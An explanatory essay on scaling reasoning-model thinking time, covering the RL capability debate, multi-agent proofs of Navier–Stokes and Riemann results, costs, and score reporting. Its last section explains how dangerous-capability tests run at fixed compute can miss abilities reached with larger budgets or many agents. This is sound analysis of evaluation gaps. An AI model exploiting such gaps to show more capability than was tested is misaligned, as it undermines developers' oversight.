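DeepSeek's experiments give a little evidence that the most effective chains of thought are not quite the ones a person would write. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For its successor, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered measured performance. They also trained R1 on thousands of examples of human-style reasoning before its RL began, mainly to make its reasoning more readable.

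o1 can solve a problem differently from people without solving it better. Lightman recalled a programming problem on which o1 kept using an odd method. He didn't consider it a stroke of genius, because the model seemed to lack the normal solution and "banged its head until it found something else". At the Olympiad, o1 got half credit on one problem that most contestants did badly on, and barely got started on another that they found easy.

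RL also begins from a model that imitates people. Cicero's planning method penalised moves that people were unlikely to make, and GRPO has a similar penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set the penalty low and replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could eventually move far from human text. But it could learn only from answers it produced, and at the start those came from imitation.

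### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave RL-trained models and their base models many tries at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on the first try, but with enough tries the base models often caught up or even solved more problems. The researchers found that the base models already sometimes produced the same reasoning as the RL-trained models, and concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on the RL-trained model's reasoning ability.

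To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its tries. Its average success rate is 2% with one try and 99.4% with 256. After RL, the model solves one problem on 90% of its tries and never solves the other, so its average is 45% with one try and 50% with 256. The RL-trained model is better for getting a single answer, but the base model is better with 35 or more tries. RL may have made one approach so dominant that the model no longer tries the rare approach that the other problem needs.

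Two replies followed within months. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers reported that a small model trained for much longer than usual, and on more varied tasks, solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure, because with hundreds of tries a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers whose reasoning was also correct, RL did extend what the models could do.

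The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, even if tiny, including proofs that nobody has written. So a solution the base model could produce may still be beyond humans. If RL raised the chance of producing a solution from one in a million to one in ten, it would only have made an existing possibility more likely, but in practice the model would have gained an ability.

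GRPO can't make that leap directly. If the model solves a problem on 2% of tries, 16 tries have a 28% chance of including at least one correct answer, but a one-in-a-million solution would almost never turn up. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard RL stalls because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no successes to learn from.

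*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that models can get around this by practising on solvable problems, which makes each step more reliable until longer chains of steps start to succeed. On a twenty-step problem, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds on 12% of tries. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

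Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RL, the model became able to solve a fair number of them, both in the mathematics set closest to the training data and in a separate benchmark, but it gradually lost the ability to solve some others. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, the model solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did on difficult benchmarks.

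In November, Bangera and Gupta (2026) reported in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that RL raised the first-try accuracy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from 58.0% to 61.3% on a set of school-level word problems. The share it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RL. That is fair for the 94.5%, but the rise to 96.9% is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a narrowing with the larger Qwen3-14B. Its first-try accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while its success within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

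None of these tests can cleanly separate an impossible problem from a very hard one. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The two November experiments also raised first-try scores by only two or three points, compared with 62 points for R1-Zero, so they are weak evidence about training on the scale of o1. OpenAI has not released o1's base model for comparison.

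There is better evidence that RL can make a model's answers less varied, which matters for Brown's argument because further attempts then add less. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and these are the problems it can stop solving after RL. A developer may therefore gain accuracy on the first answer but lose some of the benefit of test-time compute.

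### Why self-play is not an obvious next step

In Brown's comparison with Go, language models in June 2025 still lacked the self-play stage. He told Latent Space that he thought the comparison stopped holding at that stage, though he understood why many people were tempted to see self-play as the next step and perhaps the last one before superintelligence.

In Go, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat, which is what a Go player wants. Even in two-player poker that goal is debatable, because a player with such a strategy won't lose in the long run but will win less from a weak opponent than a player who exploits that opponent's mistakes. In mathematics it is unclear what winning would mean. If one copy of a model set problems and another tried to solve them, the first could win with pointlessly obscure problems. Brown expected "really weird behavior" from applying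 the same kind of self-play to mathematics.

R1-Zero's training avoids this difficulty by using questions with known answers. But unlike an opponent in self-play, those questions don't get harder as the model improves, and R1-Zero had gone through its question set 1.6 times by the end of training.

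## Has longer thinking since taken AI past human ability?

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, Brown wrote that it thought for seconds, but the aim was for later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI's later models have thought for longer. In 2025 o3 and Deep Research worked for minutes at a time. That July, an experimental model spent hours on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. By September 2026 OpenAI had a system that worked on one problem for more than three and a half days.

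The Olympiad model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and former medallists graded them. Brown stressed that it was a general reasoning model, not one built for the contest. The proofs matter for his argument because they have no short final answer that a program could check against a key, as DeepSeek's program did during R1-Zero's training.

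The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. It failed on the sixth, a puzzle about covering a 2025-by-2025 grid with tiles. Agence France-Presse reported that about a tenth of the human contestants won gold and that five had perfect scores. Ten months after o1's release, longer thinking had brought a general model to the level of the best students but not beyond it.

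### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

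OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked in parallel and exchanged results. OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the solution to the easier question. They also shared each group's best ideas with the others and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

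The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and the effort used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

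In 2024 Brown used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an answer worth a very large sum. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had found a proof together with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can say what the proof cost, because Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026).

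Both proofs go beyond anything the best mathematicians had managed on these problems, but the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge, a professional number theorist, says that he had the idea of combining two approaches and guided Claude to the right setting for them. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". People also directed the Navier–Stokes agents, but mostly by choosing where to spend effort and which of the agents' own ideas to share.

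Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof succeeds, it will show that one person could solve the problem without AI, though not nearly as fast as in Alpöge's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November.

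The pace surprised Brown too. His rule of thumb was that each year AI can solve mathematics problems that take a person about ten times longer. A school word problem takes about five seconds, an AIME problem ten minutes and an Olympiad problem 100 minutes. From this he expected AI to solve a Millennium problem around 2028, 许 reports. Even that was optimistic, because three more tenfold increases from 100 minutes come to about a year of full-time work, and mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for far longer without solving it.

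### How much of this came from longer thinking?

AI has surpassed human ability in parts of mathematics, but it is harder to attribute this to longer thinking, because the models improved at the same time. OpenAI began training its new model only on 28 August and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time.

Brown said he would not attribute even 10% of the result to the multi-agent method, according to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026), a Chinese version of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In the same answer, he said OpenAI could run the model for a very long time and have it think in parallel, both of which are test-time compute. The 10% therefore applies to the coordination of many agents, and longer thinking in general could account for a much larger share. The figure is also a judgement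 rather than a measurement, since Brown said OpenAI had not tested how long a single agent would need, and that such a test would give only one data point anyway.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October also suggests that the model is strong. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, published that month, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts. One of them proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A single prompt leaves little room for human guidance, so the model must have found most of the ideas itself. But the use of a single prompt doesn't show how long the model thought, since one prompt can start a run of five minutes or five days.

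More computation was not enough for Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August 2026. After about 650 ideas had failed, Anthropic gave Claude a longer run with 60 subagents, which did not settle the hypothesis either. The attempt did raise the share of the relevant zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The successful attempt that autumn differed in more than computing time, because Alpöge steered it and his timeline starts from a technique that OpenAI had published on 6 October.

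Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking time only by keeping the model fixed and varying the computation. Brown told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that plots of performance against thinking time show a very clear improvement on basically any reasoning benchmark. OpenAI's curves for o1 showed this improvement, and in 2026 it published newer ones for GPT-5.6, which can run as one agent or several. On some benchmarks, four agents took half as long as one. Each did half as much work as the single agent, so together they did twice as much. The pattern continued with sixteen agents, though slightly less efficiently.

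These curves support the claim that a fixed, recent model benefits from more computation. They do not show how far the benefit extends, because they cover only ordinary benchmarks and at most 16 agents. The Navier–Stokes run used a stronger model and more than 600 times as many agents on a problem nobody had solved.

### Delay, and what parallel agents can do about it

A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so thinking longer means waiting longer. Brown's solution is to have many agents work in parallel, as companies do with teams of people. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would have been about 100 years. Brown told Patel that parallel work is less efficient, because no single agent has everything in its context. Two agents may repeat the same calculation, or one may spend a day on an approach that another has already ruled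 out.

Brown described the speed-up as slightly less than proportional to the number of agents, but his own example suggests a larger loss. Four agents finished twice as fast as one instead of four times as fast, so half of their work went on repetition and coordination. If speed kept doubling with every fourfold increase in agents, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one and cost 100 times as much. A single agent could then have solved Navier–Stokes in about a year, at one-hundredth of the price. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far. Brown said careful experiments at that scale would be too expensive, and researchers should first measure what happens with 64, 128 and 256 agents.

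The loss also depends on how the agents communicate. In most multi-agent systems, one agent divides up the task and the others report back to it. A helper that doesn't understand its instructions must guess or stop and ask, and it can't consult another helper with the same difficulty. Brown's team lets any agent send a message directly into another agent's context and leaves the agents to organise themselves, according to 林. Hierarchies emerged, including something like middle managers. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so conversation made up very little of their output.

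Brown considers web research extremely easy to divide among agents, because they can read different sources at the same time. He considers mathematics fairly easy to divide, but doubts that 10,000 agents would write a much better novel than one.

Parallel agents can't remove delays that come from outside the model. Progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, but machine learning researchers have to train a model and look at the results before they know what to try next. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that this was the strongest argument for slow progress. He still held a version of this view after Navier–Stokes. 许 reports that he does not expect research to become 100 times faster overnight and called even a threefold acceleration enormous, though he would not rule out 50% or tenfold.

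This limit affects the examples Brown gave in his TED talk. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require only thought and a way to check it, but a cancer treatment would also require laboratory work and patient trials, which no amount of test-time computation can compress into 88 hours.

### Who can afford the answers?

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. That is several times the prize money, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim, but it is modest for a problem that only has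 to be solved once.

The cost is harder to justify for everyday questions. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of the two published charts for o1. He found that a 100-fold increase in thinking time raised accuracy about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. On that evidence, longer thinking is the more economical way to improve a single answer, as Brown would expect. But Ord also argues that much of what RL achieves comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought, which add to the cost every time the model runs.

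Brown replies that models also learn to think more efficiently, a point he made about the Olympiad model when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given ability falls quickly, which supports him. This is a good answer for abilities that already exist, since an expensive result may become cheap in a year or two.

This answer is weaker for the most advanced results, where much of the recent growth came from spending more. In early 2023, Brown said a language model's answer cost about a penny. A run costing $6.5 million is 650 million times as expensive, and another increase of that size would bring the price to about $4 quadrillion. Brown's economic objection to pretraining therefore also applies to thinking time. Further progress will have to come increasingly from better models and cheaper computation.

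### Tasks without an easy check

Mathematics suits longer thinking unusually well, because Lean can check whether a proof of any length is correct. Brown's main example from outside fields with this kind of check is still Deep Research, which suggests that longer thinking can help there, but not that it takes AI past leading experts.

Brown set a harder test himself in 2017, when he said with more than 90% confidence that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. In spring 2026 he told The Transcript Desk's interviewer that the prediction was "not looking great". He thought that existing models could probably write one with enough supporting software, and that the main obstacle was length, since a novel takes at least 100,000 tokens and a good writer may need more than a year. A few months later, the Navier–Stokes agents wrote as much text as 1.3 million such novels, so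 quantity of output is evidently no longer the obstacle. But a novelist has nothing like Lean to show which of two drafts is better, or whether a chapter has gone wrong.

Williams suggests that AI might keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. The evidence so far fits this but doesn't establish it. Longer thinking has helped on many kinds of task, but the clearest superhuman results are in a field where a computer can check the answer.

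### Reporting scores against computation

If a model's ability depends on how long it thinks, a single score is incomplete. Brown told The Transcript Desk's interviewer that one number per benchmark made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but is "kind of silly" for reasoning models. He wants developers to plot scores against inference compute or cost, and praised the ARC benchmarks, which test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, for already doing so. Two models with the same score may use very different amounts of compute to reach it, and a model that scores lower than another when both use little compute may score higher when both use a lot.

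The proposal matters most for safety tests. Before releasing a new model, developers check whether it crosses thresholds they have set for dangerous abilities. Suppose a company tests its model with $10 of computation per task and finds it safe. A user who links many queries together could spend $1,000 or $1 million on the same task, and would in effect have a more capable model than the one the company tested. Brown notes that this was hardly a concern with GPT-3, because linking a thousand queries would not have produced anything much more intelligent.

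No company can test every task at a million dollars a try. It could instead measure performance at several affordable budgets and project the curve upwards, which would clearly improve on a single score. But a projection can miss an ability that appears only at a much larger budget, and testing only single agents may miss what thousands can do together. Time also limits testing. Brown told Patel that developers now release new models about every two months, while the tasks models can work on are growing from hours to days and may reach months, according to 许. A company could not finish a full test of a three-month task before the next model was due.
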